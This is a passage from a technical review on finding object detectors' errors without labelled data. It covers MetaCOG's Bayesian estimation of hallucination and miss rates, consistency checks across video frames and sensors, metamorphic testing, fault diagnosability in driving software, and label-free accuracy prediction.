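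Users normally take these rates from labelled training data or tune them by hand. In 2011, Mahler and colleagues proposed a filter that estimates both rates while it tracks. Rezatofighi, Gould and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Target Tracking with Time-Varying Clutter Rate and Detection Profile*, applied it to microscope recordings of living cells, where error rates can change partway through. Injecting insulin into pancreatic cells, for instance, makes the images brighter and noisier. Their system estimates the two rates with Mahler's filter and passes them to a conventional tracking filter. They used two filters because a filter tracks less accurately when it has to estimate its error rates than when it is given them. The combination outperformed leading particle trackers on synthetic and real recordings.

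Punchihewa and colleagues use a single filter for both jobs. It treats clutter as detections from a second population of objects, called "clutter generators", which jump to a random place in every frame. A real object's last position, by contrast, is a good guide to its next one. The filter therefore attributes detections that fit a smooth path to real objects and the rest to clutter generators. The clutter rate is the inferred number of generators multiplied by the chance that each produces a detection.

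The filter uses a Beta distribution to represent uncertainty about each tracked object's detection probability. The distribution has two parameters, s and t, and a mean of s/(s + t). In the simulations, a new object started with s = 9 and t = 1, for a mean of 0.9. A detection adds one to s and a miss adds one to t, so a miss would lower that first estimate to 9/11, or 0.82. Before each frame, the filter also widens the distribution without moving its mean, which gives old evidence less weight and lets the estimate follow gradual changes. The method assumes that the rates don't change quickly compared with the frame rate.

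They simulated up to ten objects moving through a square two kilometres wide, under four sets of conditions:

| Scenario | Share of objects detected in each frame | False detections per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 10 |
| 2 | 85% | 10 |
| 3 | 97% | 70 |
| 4 | 95% | 25 to 35, varying |

The new filter tracked the objects and estimated both rates accurately. The 2011 filter began to fail in scenario 1 and failed completely in scenarios 2 and 3. The conditions favoured the new filter because the simulated objects moved just as it assumes. Its starting guess of 0.9 for the detection probability was also always within seven percentage points of the true value, so the simulations test its ability to learn the clutter rate more than its ability to learn the detection probability.

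They also tested the filter on two real videos, the KITTI street scene and one from a surveillance benchmark called PETS2009. The estimated clutter rate nearly matched the true rate on PETS2009 and came close on KITTI. The "true" rate is an average of the false detections over ten frames, because even with labels nobody can observe the underlying rate directly. They made no such comparison for the detection probability on video. The user also had to specify where objects were likely to enter each scene, with seven places in the PETS2009 video and three in the KITTI one.

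A tracking filter can estimate how many objects it has never detected. *Robust Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Filter with Unknown Detection Probability* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that keeps a separate estimate of this number. At each frame, the filter adds the expected number of new arrivals and multiplies the total by 1 − P_D, where P_D is the probability that the detector detects an object in that frame. If P_D is 0.8, a fifth of the undetected objects are expected to remain undetected after each frame. The estimate depends on the assumed arrivals and on P_D, which the filter learns from objects it has detected. The estimate would be far too low if the scene contained objects that the detector can't recognise from any view.

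### MetaGen and people's knowledge of their own vision

People sometimes know that what they see isn't real, as when they see a mirage on a hot road and don't believe it is water. In psychology, Berke and colleagues argue that people can do this because they have a model of how their own vision works, a form of metacognition (knowledge of one's own mental processes). People learn this model without access to the computations in their visual system, and often without anyone telling them when they are wrong. If someone notices an object at the edge of their vision and it disappears when they look straight at it, they can conclude they were mistaken, because objects don't just vanish.

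The analogy suggests that a program could learn a detector's error rates from its outputs, but it doesn't show that any particular program does so accurately. Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Learning a metacognition for object perception*, made a first attempt with a model called MetaGen. It takes a list of labels for each view of a scene, without positions. For each class, it estimates a miss rate and the probability that the detector reports the class when the scene contains no such object.

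Suppose the detector reports a cone and a cylinder in one view of a scene, both objects and a sphere in another, and only a cone in a third. The most likely explanation is that the scene contains a cone and a cylinder, and that the detector missed the cylinder once and hallucinated the sphere once. MetaGen raises its estimates of the miss rate for cylinders and the hallucination rate for spheres, and lowers its estimate of the miss rate for cones. It uses the new estimates to interpret the next scene.

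This model has the same statistical basis as the car-park model, with scenes in place of bays. It improves on a majority vote because it can treat each class differently. Suppose a detector finds a bowl in only 40% of views when one is present, and hallucinates one in 2% of views when none is. If half of all scenes contain a bowl, two reports in five views make it about 99% likely that a bowl is present, whereas a majority vote would conclude that there is none.

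The 2020 tests used 35,000 simulated vision systems, each of which processed 75 scenes with 5 to 15 views per scene. After 40 scenes, MetaGen's typical error (root mean squared error) was about 4 percentage points for hallucination rates and 6 for miss rates, compared with 10 for always guessing the average. It identified scene contents with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for a majority vote and 80.7% for a version of MetaGen with fixed error rates. MetaGen's advantage was largest for poor vision systems. When about a third of the reports were wrong, its accuracy was 58.9% and the majority vote's was 19.2%.

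### How MetaCOG works

MetaCOG, which Berke and colleagues published in its final form in 2024, adds positions in three-dimensional space. For each frame, it is given the camera's position and direction and a list of detections, each with a class label and the pixel coordinates of the box's centre. It is also given the points at which the camera moves to a new scene. It doesn't use the boxes' sizes or confidence scores.

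MetaCOG describes the detector with two numbers per class. The hallucination rate λ is the average number of hallucinations of that class per frame. The model assumes that hallucinations are independent of one another and fall at random within and across images, so their number in a frame follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k hallucinations) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

With λ = 0.2, for example, 82% of frames contain no hallucination of that class, 16% contain one and about 2% contain more. Unlike f in the car park, λ is a rate per image and can exceed 1.

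The other number, p, is the probability that the detector reports an object of that class when it is in view. A detector sometimes draws two or more boxes on one object, so the model uses a geometric distribution for the number of detections per object:

P(k detections) = (1 − p) × pᵏ

The chance of no detection, 1 − p, is the miss rate. This formula fits good detectors poorly because, with p = 0.8, it predicts an average of four detections per object per frame, whereas a detector that uses NMS usually returns one. This mismatch may matter less for the estimated miss rates, since MetaCOG updates them by counting objects with no matching detection.

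MetaCOG starts with every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely and an expected λ of 1. It represents uncertainty about p with a Beta distribution, as the tracking filter does, and uncertainty about the rate λ with a Gamma distribution. Under the standard rule for updating a Gamma distribution, three hallucinated umbrellas in 20 frames would change the expected λ for umbrellas from 1 to (1 + 3)/(1 + 20), or 0.19. The estimates after one scene become the starting point for the next.

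The model also needs assumptions about scenes. A scene is a set of objects, each with a class and a position in the room. Under a strict rule of object permanence, this set stays the same in every frame, whatever the detector reports. The objects don't move, and no two can occupy the same space.

MetaCOG then uses Bayes' rule to judge combinations of scenes and error rates. If D is the detections, W the scenes, V the error rates and C the camera positions, then

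P(V, W | D, C) ∝ ∏ₜ P(Dₜ | Wₜ, Vₜ, Cₜ) × P(Vₜ) × P(Wₜ)

where t numbers the scenes. The first factor is the probability that a detector with these error rates would produce these detections in this scene. Suppose that 15 chair detections from different viewpoints all point to the same spot on the floor. An empty room could produce them only if the detector hallucinated 15 chairs and they happened to line up. A room with one chair explains them easily, and it also implies that any views of that spot without a detection are misses.

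There are too many combinations of objects and error rates to check them all, so MetaCOG uses a particle filter. It keeps 100 "particles", each a complete guess at the objects in the scene and the detector's error rates. It improves each particle over 200 rounds. In each round, it proposes adding or removing an object, then moving one, then changing the error rates. It accepts each proposal with a probability that is higher if the change makes the detections more probable.

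MetaCOG uses the detections to guide its proposals, because good proposals save time. A single detection shows an object's direction from the camera but not its distance, so MetaCOG often proposes a new object somewhere along that line of sight. Detections from other viewpoints then make the positions where the lines cross more probable. MetaCOG is most likely to propose removing objects that have few detections.

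To identify the detector's errors, MetaCOG projects the objects in a particle onto each image. It matches each detection to the nearest object of the same class, if one lies within 200 pixels. Unmatched detections count as hallucinations and unmatched objects as misses. MetaCOG then outputs estimated hallucination and miss rates for each class, averaged over the particles, along with the most probable set of objects for each scene. It can also reinterpret earlier scenes using its final estimates.

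### Three detectors in a rendered room

Berke and colleagues tested MetaCOG on 100 scenes they rendered in the ThreeDWorld simulator. Each scene was a room containing up to three objects from five classes: potted plants, chairs, bowls, televisions and umbrellas. All objects of a class had the same shape. A virtual camera circled the room and took 20 frames. RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR, all trained on COCO photographs, processed the frames. MetaCOG learned the detectors' error rates from 50 scenes, without labels, and then interpreted the other 50.

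The estimated rates had a correlation of 0.878 with the true ones, but there were only 30 rates, two for each of five classes and three detectors. The mean squared error fell by 96% over the 50 scenes, mostly in the first 20. However, MetaCOG's initial estimate was very poor. It started at one hallucination per class per frame, while Faster R-CNN's true rate was below 0.05 for every class. For that detector, just learning that hallucinations are rare would remove most of the initial error.

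Individual estimates can also be far off even when the correlation is high. DETR hallucinated 0.79 umbrellas per frame, but MetaCOG estimated 0.25. The "true" rates, such as 0.79, also depend on MetaCOG's matching rule, which counts a detection as correct if it is within 200 pixels of an object of the same class. The detectors' error rates could be quite different under the usual standard, which requires an IoU of at least 0.5.

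To measure accuracy, Berke and colleagues divided the number of correct detections in a frame by the total number of correct detections, false detections and missed objects. A detection was correct if its centre fell inside the true box. They compared MetaCOG with the detectors' own output and with a version of MetaCOG that never learned, in which the hallucination rate stayed at 1 and the miss rate at 50%. The results on the 50 test scenes were:

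| Detector | mAP | Accuracy of detector alone | With fixed error rates | With learned error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 36.3 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Faster R-CNN | 41.1 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| DETR | 49.2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Like the full model, the version with fixed error rates represents scenes in three dimensions and assumes object permanence. For RetinaNet, these features brought almost no benefit until MetaCOG learned the error rates. For Faster R-CNN, the fixed rates made results worse because they implied far more hallucinations than the detector produced, so the model discarded many correct detections. Adding such a model to a detector with guessed error rates may therefore give worse results than the detector alone.

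For DETR, combining the views was enough to double the accuracy of the detector alone, and learning the rates brought no clear gain over fixing them. Berke and colleagues explain that the fixed rates were already close to the true ones, since DETR missed objects in about half of their appearances and often hallucinated umbrellas. They also suggest that the poor quality of the input made the true rates harder to learn, which would mean that the method estimates error rates least well for the detectors whose errors matter most.

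DETR had the highest mAP of the three detectors, but its accuracy was low because of how Berke and colleagues chose which detections to keep. Engineers usually set a confidence threshold using labelled images, but the experiment was meant to do without labels. Berke and colleagues instead kept the five most confident detections in each frame, even though no scene had more than three objects. This made little difference to RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, which rarely returned more than five boxes, but DETR often did. MetaCOG's estimates apply to the detector together with this filter, and DETR with an ordinary threshold would have had different error rates.

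Results were weaker on a harder set of rendered scenes with several rooms. Faster R-CNN alone had an accuracy of 0.57 on the test scenes, and MetaCOG raised this to 0.60. The 95% intervals, 0.51 to 0.63 and 0.54 to 0.67, overlap so much that the gain could be due to chance. The version with fixed rates had an accuracy of 0.46.

### Retraining a detector on inferred labels

Once MetaCOG has inferred where the objects are, it can label the images. Berke and colleagues projected the inferred objects onto the 1,000 training frames, drew a box 50 pixels wide around each object and retrained Faster R-CNN on the labeled frames. The detector's accuracy on the test scenes rose from 0.69 to 0.81, above the 0.76 that MetaCOG had achieved with the original detector. Running MetaCOG on the retrained detector's output raised accuracy further, to 0.85.

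A detector retrained on MetaCOG's labels can outperform MetaCOG if MetaCOG's mistakes vary from scene to scene, because the network can then learn what the correct labels have in common. Part of the gain may also come from practice with the rendered objects, since the original detector had learned from photographs and the same five objects appeared in the training and test scenes. The accuracy measure checks only the centre of each box, so it wouldn't show whether training on fixed-size boxes had made the detector worse at judging object size. Retraining requires access to the detector's weights.

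### 40,000 simulated detectors

Berke and colleagues also simulated 40,000 detectors to test how well MetaCOG works across the full range of error rates, which three detectors can't cover. They used a simplified MetaCOG without object positions, much like MetaGen. Each scene contained objects from some of five classes, and every object was always in view. Each simulated detector processed 75 scenes of 5 to 15 frames each.

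At the end, the mean squared error of the estimated rates was 0.0017, so a typical error was about 4 percentage points. The estimates were only slightly worse for detectors that made more mistakes. MetaCOG identified the classes in a scene with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for a version with fixed rates. The difference was small because most of the simulated detectors were fairly good. When 42% of a detector's reports were wrong, learning the rates raised accuracy by 21.8 percentage points.

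The experiment shows that the inference procedure works when its assumptions are true, which they may not be for real detectors. The simulated detectors made independent errors from frame to frame, as the model assumes. Berke and colleagues also drew the detectors' error rates from the same distribution that MetaCOG used as its starting belief, with a mean of one in six.

### Errors that recur from view to view

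The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for hallucinations, because some have a cause in the scene. Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021), in *Hallucination In Object Detection*, studied detectors that check whether bicycles have all their parts. Their dataset has 10,000 photographs of bicycles with labels for 22 parts, including missing ones. Popular detectors reported missing parts as present, and sometimes placed the box exactly where the part should have been.

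A detector that hallucinates a missing saddle in this way may well do so from most sides of the bicycle. The detections would then agree on a single point in space, as they would for a real saddle. If a detector finds objects in 80% of views and is assumed to hallucinate at a given spot in only 10%, each repeated detection multiplies the odds that the object is real by eight. Ten detections multiply the odds by about a billion, so more video makes the wrong conclusion more certain.

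Recurring misses cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the same detector recognises an unusual chair only from the front, in two views out of ten. If real and false objects are equally common, the model gives the chair a less than 0.1% chance of being real. It then counts the two correct detections as hallucinations and fails to count the eight misses. If the detector never reports the chair, the model has no evidence that the chair exists.

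Ordinary video makes this worse because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A car waiting at a traffic light may record hundreds of frames of a parked van. If a reflection hides the van in one frame, it probably hides it in most of them, so together they provide little more evidence than a single frame. MetaCOG's test scenes avoided much of this problem because their 20 frames came from points spread along the camera's path around the room.

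### Moving objects and real video

The published tests of MetaCOG with real detectors used rendered scenes, as do the examples on the *MetaCOG model demos* page. In these scenes, nothing moved and the camera's position was known exactly. A robot or a car has to estimate its own position. If the estimate is wrong, the model predicts an object in the wrong part of the image, and a correct detection can count as both a hallucination and a miss. Berke and colleagues note that methods for inferring a camera's path already exist, but they didn't test MetaCOG with one.

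They also propose that, for moving objects, the model would infer a path instead of a single position, with a preference for smooth motion. Tracking filters already do this, and Punchihewa and colleagues' results on the PETS2009 and KITTI videos are encouraging for that part of the problem. However, their filter works in the image plane, so it cannot distinguish an object that passes behind another from one that the detector has missed.

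Following an object while it is hidden is still difficult. *iSEE* (2026) describes a system that learns object permanence from unlabelled video, and reports that it sometimes loses track of hidden objects in LA-CATER, a synthetic benchmark. The predicted position may move the wrong way, move when the object is still, or stay still when the object moves. The system also loses some hidden cars in KITTI's real street scenes. A monitor that relied on such predictions would attribute some of these errors to the detector. If it predicted that a hidden car would come out on the left and the car came out on the right, it would record a miss on the left and perhaps a hallucination on the right.

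Some systems for real video use object permanence to correct a detector's output without estimating its error rates. *Albireo* (2026) is designed for small devices that can't run a detector on every frame. It predicts where each object will be, runs the detector when the predictions become too uncertain, and keeps a confirmed object on its list if the detector briefly misses it. It doesn't change the detector. The 2022 method for recovering hidden pedestrians changes a two-stage detector's candidate regions to control where it searches. In one example, it kept detecting a person through 30 frames behind a street light. The method needs no retraining, but someone with only the detector's final boxes couldn't use it.

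Speed is another obstacle to using MetaCOG on live video. The main experiment ran on 36 processors for about 100 hours. It covered three detectors, four orderings of the scenes and two versions of the model, so each run on a 20-frame scene took roughly an hour or more of processor time. An engineer could accept this when auditing a sample of recordings, but it is too slow for checking a car's detector during driving.

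## What do contradictions between outputs reveal?

Error rates describe a detector's average behaviour, but reviewing a crash or deciding whether a car should brake requires knowing whether a particular output is wrong. Contradictions between outputs can help show this without labelled images. Suppose a detector reports a car in one video frame, nothing in the next, and a car in the same place in the frame after that. A car can't disappear for a thirtieth of a second, so at least one of the three outputs is wrong.

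If a detector reports a car in the first and third of three consecutive video frames but not in the middle one, the contradiction doesn't show which output is wrong. The detector may have missed a real car in the middle frame or hallucinated one in the other two. If it makes the same mistake in all three frames, the outputs don't contradict each other.

### Neighbouring video frames

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned such checks into short programs called model assertions. An assertion takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where zero means no sign of an error. Three of their assertions check a detector called SSD on video from a street camera. A fourth compares a camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. They sampled 50 cases in which each assertion fired and checked by hand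 whether the detector had made an error:

| Assertion | When it fires | Share of firings with a detector error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | A vehicle disappears briefly and returns | 96% |
| Appear | A vehicle appears only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | A LiDAR box has no matching camera box | 98% |

With only 50 cases, the true figure for the "appear" assertion could be anywhere from about 76% to 95%. In the remaining flicker and appear cases, the mistake was in matching boxes across frames to the same vehicle. The table covers only false alarms, and Kang and colleagues did not measure what share of the detector's errors the assertions caught.

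An object may also disappear from the output because it has left the view. The flicker assertion allows for this by permitting one change within a set time. A car that drives out of the picture changes once, from present to absent, whereas a flickering car changes twice because it disappears and returns. But a cyclist hidden behind a van for half a second also changes twice, which sets off a false alarm. The check also needs closely spaced frames, so Kang and colleagues could not use it on NuScenes, a driving dataset with two labelled frames per second.

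*Albireo* attributes flicker to partial occlusion, motion blur, and changes in lighting or scale, any of which can push a visible object's score below the threshold for a frame. The system fills these gaps only briefly, because otherwise it would keep reporting objects that were no longer there.

The right time limit depends on the sensor. *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) found longer gaps in radar detections than in LiDAR detections, but LiDAR's false detections were more consistent from frame to frame. A rule that flags brief appearances would therefore miss many of LiDAR's false detections. The study's trackers lost some objects even when given the true positions, so trackers can also cause gaps.

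Contradictions can expose errors that confidence scores would not. When Kang and colleagues took the errors each video assertion found and ranked them by confidence, the top ones reached the 94th percentile among all boxes. A vehicle missed during flicker has no score, so they used the average score of the boxes in the surrounding frames.

The assertions also helped improve the detector. If a vehicle's detection flickers, a program can fill in the missing box from its position in nearby frames. Retraining SSD on 1,000 frames labeled automatically in this way, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion, raised its mAP on the street video from 34.4 to 49.9. Some of that gain may have come just from training on footage from the same camera, because SSD had originally been trained on still photographs. In a separate experiment with correct labels, choosing frames with the help of the assertions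 reached an mAP of 62 with 40% fewer labels than choosing frames at random.

### The two images of a stereo camera

A stereo camera takes two images at the same moment from slightly different positions, so nothing can move between them. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2018) used both stereo pairs and neighbouring video frames to look for misses. If the detector found an object in one image but not at the corresponding place in the other, they treated that place as a candidate miss.

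Some candidates are false alarms. The first detection may have been a hallucination, or something may hide the object in the second image. Ramanagopal and colleagues therefore trained a classifier that uses features of each candidate to separate real misses from false alarms. They trained it only on synthetic images from a game engine, which records where every object is, so they needed no human labels. On KITTI's real street scenes, the classifier identified real misses with an average precision of 0.94.

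That figure is high, but an object the detector misses in both images never becomes a candidate. Such misses are probably common with stereo pairs, because the two images are so alike that whatever hides a pedestrian from one camera usually hides the pedestrian from the other.

### Different sensors and different detectors

A LiDAR works in the dark and a camera detects colour, so the two are less likely to fail together. The "agree" assertion compares them by projecting the LiDAR detector's 3D boxes onto the camera image and counting those that don't overlap any camera box. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that compares camera and LiDAR detections on a real test vehicle while it drives.

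Such comparisons only work if both sensors place objects in the same coordinates. If someone knocks the camera out of position, its boxes will no longer line up with the LiDAR's, even if both detectors work perfectly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends cross-sensor checks for finding such calibration faults, and timestamp checks for software faults that cause missing or outdated frames.

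A second detector can also look for contradictions in the same image. Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, compared two ways of doing this. In one, a second person detector checked the first, and the monitor raised an alarm if the second found a person where the first had not. In the other, the second detector looked for eight body parts, such as heads and hands, and the monitor raised an alarm if it found a part that belonged to no detected person. They tested three detector designs on 11,691 COCO photographs, about a third of which contained at least one missed person:

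| Design | Images with misses found by a second person detector | Images with misses found by a body-part detector | Share of body-part alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 10% | 44% | 77% |
| YOLOX | 20% | 40% | 85% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3% | 42% | 79% |

The second person detector was of little use because it usually missed the same people as the first. This failure of conditional independence also spoils the error-rate estimates, and here it meant that comparing the two detectors raised few alarms. A person behind a table may be hard to recognise as a person, but the head is still easy to recognise.

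Schwaiger and colleagues also trained a single detector to find both people and parts. Contradictions within its output exposed 45% to 52% of the images with misses. For finding misses, having two outputs that answer different questions therefore seems to matter more than having two separate networks.

The monitor also flagged person boxes that contained no body part as possible false positives, but this worked much less well. It caught false positives in only 9% to 21% of the COCO photographs that had any, probably because an object that looks like a person often has something that looks like a torso.

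### Altered copies of an image

An observer who can submit inputs can also create contradictions on purpose. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) defines metamorphic testing as checking whether a program's outputs for related inputs are related as they should be. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input. For example, if someone adds a bird to an empty part of a photograph of elephants, the detector should still find the same elephants.

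Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, built a program called MetaOD that runs this test automatically. It works as follows:

1. Cut objects out of 1,000 COCO photographs and keep the largest 10%.
2. Run the detector on a new photograph.
3. Choose a cut-out that resembles an object already in the photograph, resize it to match, and paste it nearby without covering anything.
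4. Run the detector again and ignore its detection of the pasted object.
5. Report a failure if the remaining boxes differ from the original ones in number or label, or if any has moved too far.

Wang and Su applied MetaOD to 500 photographs and eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft whose internals are secret. Of 292,206 altered images, 38,345 (13%) produced a failure. The rate was 11% for IBM's service, 16% for Amazon's, and within or just below that range for the other six. In one example, a detector stopped reporting a cyclist and several cars after MetaOD added another vehicle to the street. The experiment cost about $540 in fees.

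MetaOD chooses positions that are likely to cause failures, so the 13% is not an estimate of how often these detectors fail on ordinary photographs. In a preliminary experiment with 14,850 altered images, pasting a bird close to an existing object caused 2,529 failures, compared with 1,454 for random positions. When an image produced a failure, MetaOD also moved the pasted object towards the centre of the scene to find more failures.

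MetaOD treats the detector's output on the original photograph as correct. If the detector hallucinates a dog in the original but not in the altered image, MetaOD reports a failure even though the second output is better. If the detector misses a car in both images, the test passes. The test therefore finds unstable detections, and the error may be in either output.

The editing may also cause some failures. Wang and Su argue that their altered images look natural because automatic visual similarity scores between each one and its original are 98% to 99%. But most of each picture is unchanged, so the score would be high even if the pasted object looked odd. *DILLEMA* (2025), which uses generative models to alter images, used a more direct test by asking people to look at the results. Only one of 300 altered images no longer matched its original label, although this test was for image classification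 rather than detection.

Editing an image can make a detector look better as well as worse. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO seemed to find generated objects suspiciously easily. The researchers therefore inserted plain white and grey ovals to test whether sharp edges alone were enough to trigger a detection. MetaOD avoids this problem by ignoring the pasted object, but the pasted object's edges could still affect how the detector responds to the objects beside it.

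Wang and Su also retrained a detector on images that had caused failures. Its mAP on 100 driving images was 10.5, compared with 9.3 after the same amount of extra training on the original images. Training on altered images that MetaOD had not selected for causing failures gave an mAP of 8.6. This suggests that the failures carry useful information, but 100 images is a small test. Agreement across altered copies of an image can also be used to estimate a detector's overall accuracy, rather than to find individual errors.

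### Tracing a contradiction to a faulty component

When a camera and a radar disagree, either could be wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes comparing both with a prediction of the current scene, based on earlier scenes and the car's own movement. If the camera's data are far from the prediction and the radar's are close to it, the camera is probably at fault. A robot could also act to help find out which sensor is wrong. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes a method that predicts the outputs each possible fault would produce, and uses the robot's control inputs to make the faults easier to tell apart.

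Adding a third sensor is a simpler way to identify a faulty one, provided only one is faulty. If the radar and the LiDAR agree with each other but not with the camera, an observer would conclude that the camera is wrong. But the same pattern appears when the radar and the LiDAR have both missed an object that the camera detected.

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, extend this reasoning to larger systems, using a theory from the 1960s about computers that test one another. They draw the system as a graph. Each node is a module, such as a detector, and each edge is a consistency test in which one module checks another. A working module always gives the right verdict on the module it checks, while a faulty module's verdict could be anything. A system is t-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, provided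 that there are no more than t of them. For n modules, this is true if and only if:

1. n is at least 2t + 1, so that the faulty modules are a minority.
2. At least t other modules check each module.
3. For every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p modules checks more than p modules outside the group.

Their example is a ring of five modules, in which module 1 checks module 2, module 2 checks module 3, and so on until module 5 checks module 1. The possible results are:

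| Test | Only module 1 is faulty | Modules 1 and 2 are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 checks 2 | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |
| 2 checks 3 | Pass | Pass or fail |
| 3 checks 4 | Pass | Pass |
| 4 checks 5 | Pass | Pass |
| 5 checks 1 | Fail | Fail |

If the observer knows that only one module is faulty, the results are enough to identify it. If two may be faulty, the results are not enough, because a faulty module 2 could still pass module 3, which would make the two columns identical. Five modules are enough to satisfy the first condition for t = 2, but each module is checked by only one other, so the second condition fails. If every module also checked the one two places after it, all three conditions would hold, and the observer could identify any two faulty modules.

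### Tests in a driving simulator

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) applies the framework to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator that supplies the ground truth. Apollo detects obstacles separately with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, and a fourth module combines the results. The monitor receives only the four lists of obstacles. It runs three tests on each pair of lists, 18 in total. The first fails if the lists contain different numbers of obstacles in the area both sensors cover, the second if matched obstacles are more than 2.5 metres apart, and the third if their class labels differ.

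Each module and each list can fail in certain ways, which makes 16 possible faults in total. How many of them the tests are guaranteed to identify depends on what the tests do when something is wrong:

| Assumption about the tests | Neither output is wrong | One output is wrong | Both outputs are wrong | Faults guaranteed to be identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Pass | Fail | Fail | Up to 5 |
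| Weak-OR | Pass | Fail | Pass or fail | Up to 3 |
| Weaker-OR | Pass | Pass or fail | Pass or fail | None |

The last row seems closest to reality. Two detectors with similar training can make the same mistake, which rules out the first row. The second row is also too optimistic for a test that only counts obstacles, because a camera detector that misses one car and hallucinates another still reports the right number. Antonante and colleagues used the last row's assumption for one of their methods, which looks for the smallest set of faults that could explain the failed tests. The last row still assumes that tests never raise false alarms.

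Their most accurate method replaces these fixed rules with probabilities learned from labelled examples. In their proposed Noisy-OR model, each fault has some chance of making a test fail, and each correct output has a small chance of causing a false alarm. If those chances are 90% and 2%, a test of two outputs fails 4% of the time when both are right, 90% when one is wrong and 99% when both are wrong. The 99% figure is unrealistic for shared errors, since two detectors that miss the same pedestrian agree with each other.

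The researchers ran ten difficult scenarios, such as an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked one. They compared their methods with two simple rules, one that blames both outputs whenever a test fails and one that blames only the sensor that engineers trust less:

| Method | Accuracy in identifying faults | Accuracy in detecting that some fault exists |
|---|---|---|
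| Probabilistic | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame the less trusted output | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Blame both outputs | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The probabilistic method was only slightly better at identifying faults than always blaming the less trusted sensor, and the test set had just 165 samples. High accuracy is easy to achieve here because most of the 16 possible faults are absent most of the time. The method's precision was 85% and its recall 67%, so it missed a third of the faults. It was worse than the simple rules at detecting whether anything was wrong because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. Adding tests that compare consecutive moments raised its accuracy in identifying faults only from 93.3% to 93.6%.

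In another scenario not used in training, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected the deer and the camera detector did not, so the test comparing them failed. The monitor raised the alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten repetitions in different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms.

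But the alarm stopped before the collision. As the car approached, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's, and for a few metres both the LiDAR and the camera missed it. Because their outputs agreed, every test passed, and the monitor reported no fault while the deer was directly ahead. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test would consider that a deer detected a moment ago has probably not vanished. That would help only because the radar had already detected the deer. If every sensor had missed it from the start, no test could have found a contradiction.

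## Can overall accuracy be predicted from unlabelled images?

Contradictions point to individual errors, but someone deciding whether to use a detector in a new city usually wants a single figure for its accuracy there, such as mAP. Measuring mAP requires labelled images from that city, so some researchers have tried to predict it from unlabelled ones.

### Fitting a line to labelled datasets

The idea comes from image classification. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, defined the task as estimating a trained classifier's accuracy on a test set without labels, and called it AutoEval. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, applied it to detectors. Their procedure for vehicles was:

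1. Collect labelled images from ten sources, including COCO, KITTI and Cityscapes.
2. Make 50 altered sets of 250 images from each source, for example by changing the brightness or sharpness. The original labels still show where the vehicles are.
3. Run the detector on every set. Use the labels to calculate its mAP, and calculate a score S that doesn't need labels.
4. Fit a straight line, mAP = w₀ + w₁S, to the results.
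5. Calculate S for the new, unlabelled images and read the mAP off the line.

Suppose that sets with a score S of 0.5 have an mAP of 20, and sets with a score of 0.7 have an mAP of 40. The line through these two points is mAP = 100S − 30, so a new set with a score of 0.62 has an estimated mAP of 32.

Fitting the line requires labelled images, although the new images need no labels. The line describes only one detector, so if a supplier updates the network, someone should run the new version on the labelled sets and refit the line. Above all, the method assumes that the score and the mAP are related in the same way on the new images as on the labelled ones. Any estimator needs some assumption of this kind, because none works for every possible shift.

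To test the method, Yang and colleagues fitted the line on nine of the ten sources and predicted the mAP on the unaltered photographs of the remaining one, repeating this for each source. They report root mean squared errors, but each dataset has only one estimate, so its error is the gap between the estimated and true mAP. The averages below are means of these gaps, in mAP points.

### Confidence scores

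The average confidence of the detector's boxes is the score that needs the least access. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) used confidence to predict classifiers' accuracy on new data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence, which counts the scores below a threshold instead of averaging all the scores. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of labelled validation images, and 10% of its scores on those images are below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of its scores on new images are below 0.7, its estimated error rate is 25%.

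A classifier gives every image a score, but a detector gives scores only to the objects it reports. In fog, a detector might miss the distant cars and still detect the near ones. The average confidence of its boxes could then stay the same or rise while its recall fell.

### Agreement between altered copies

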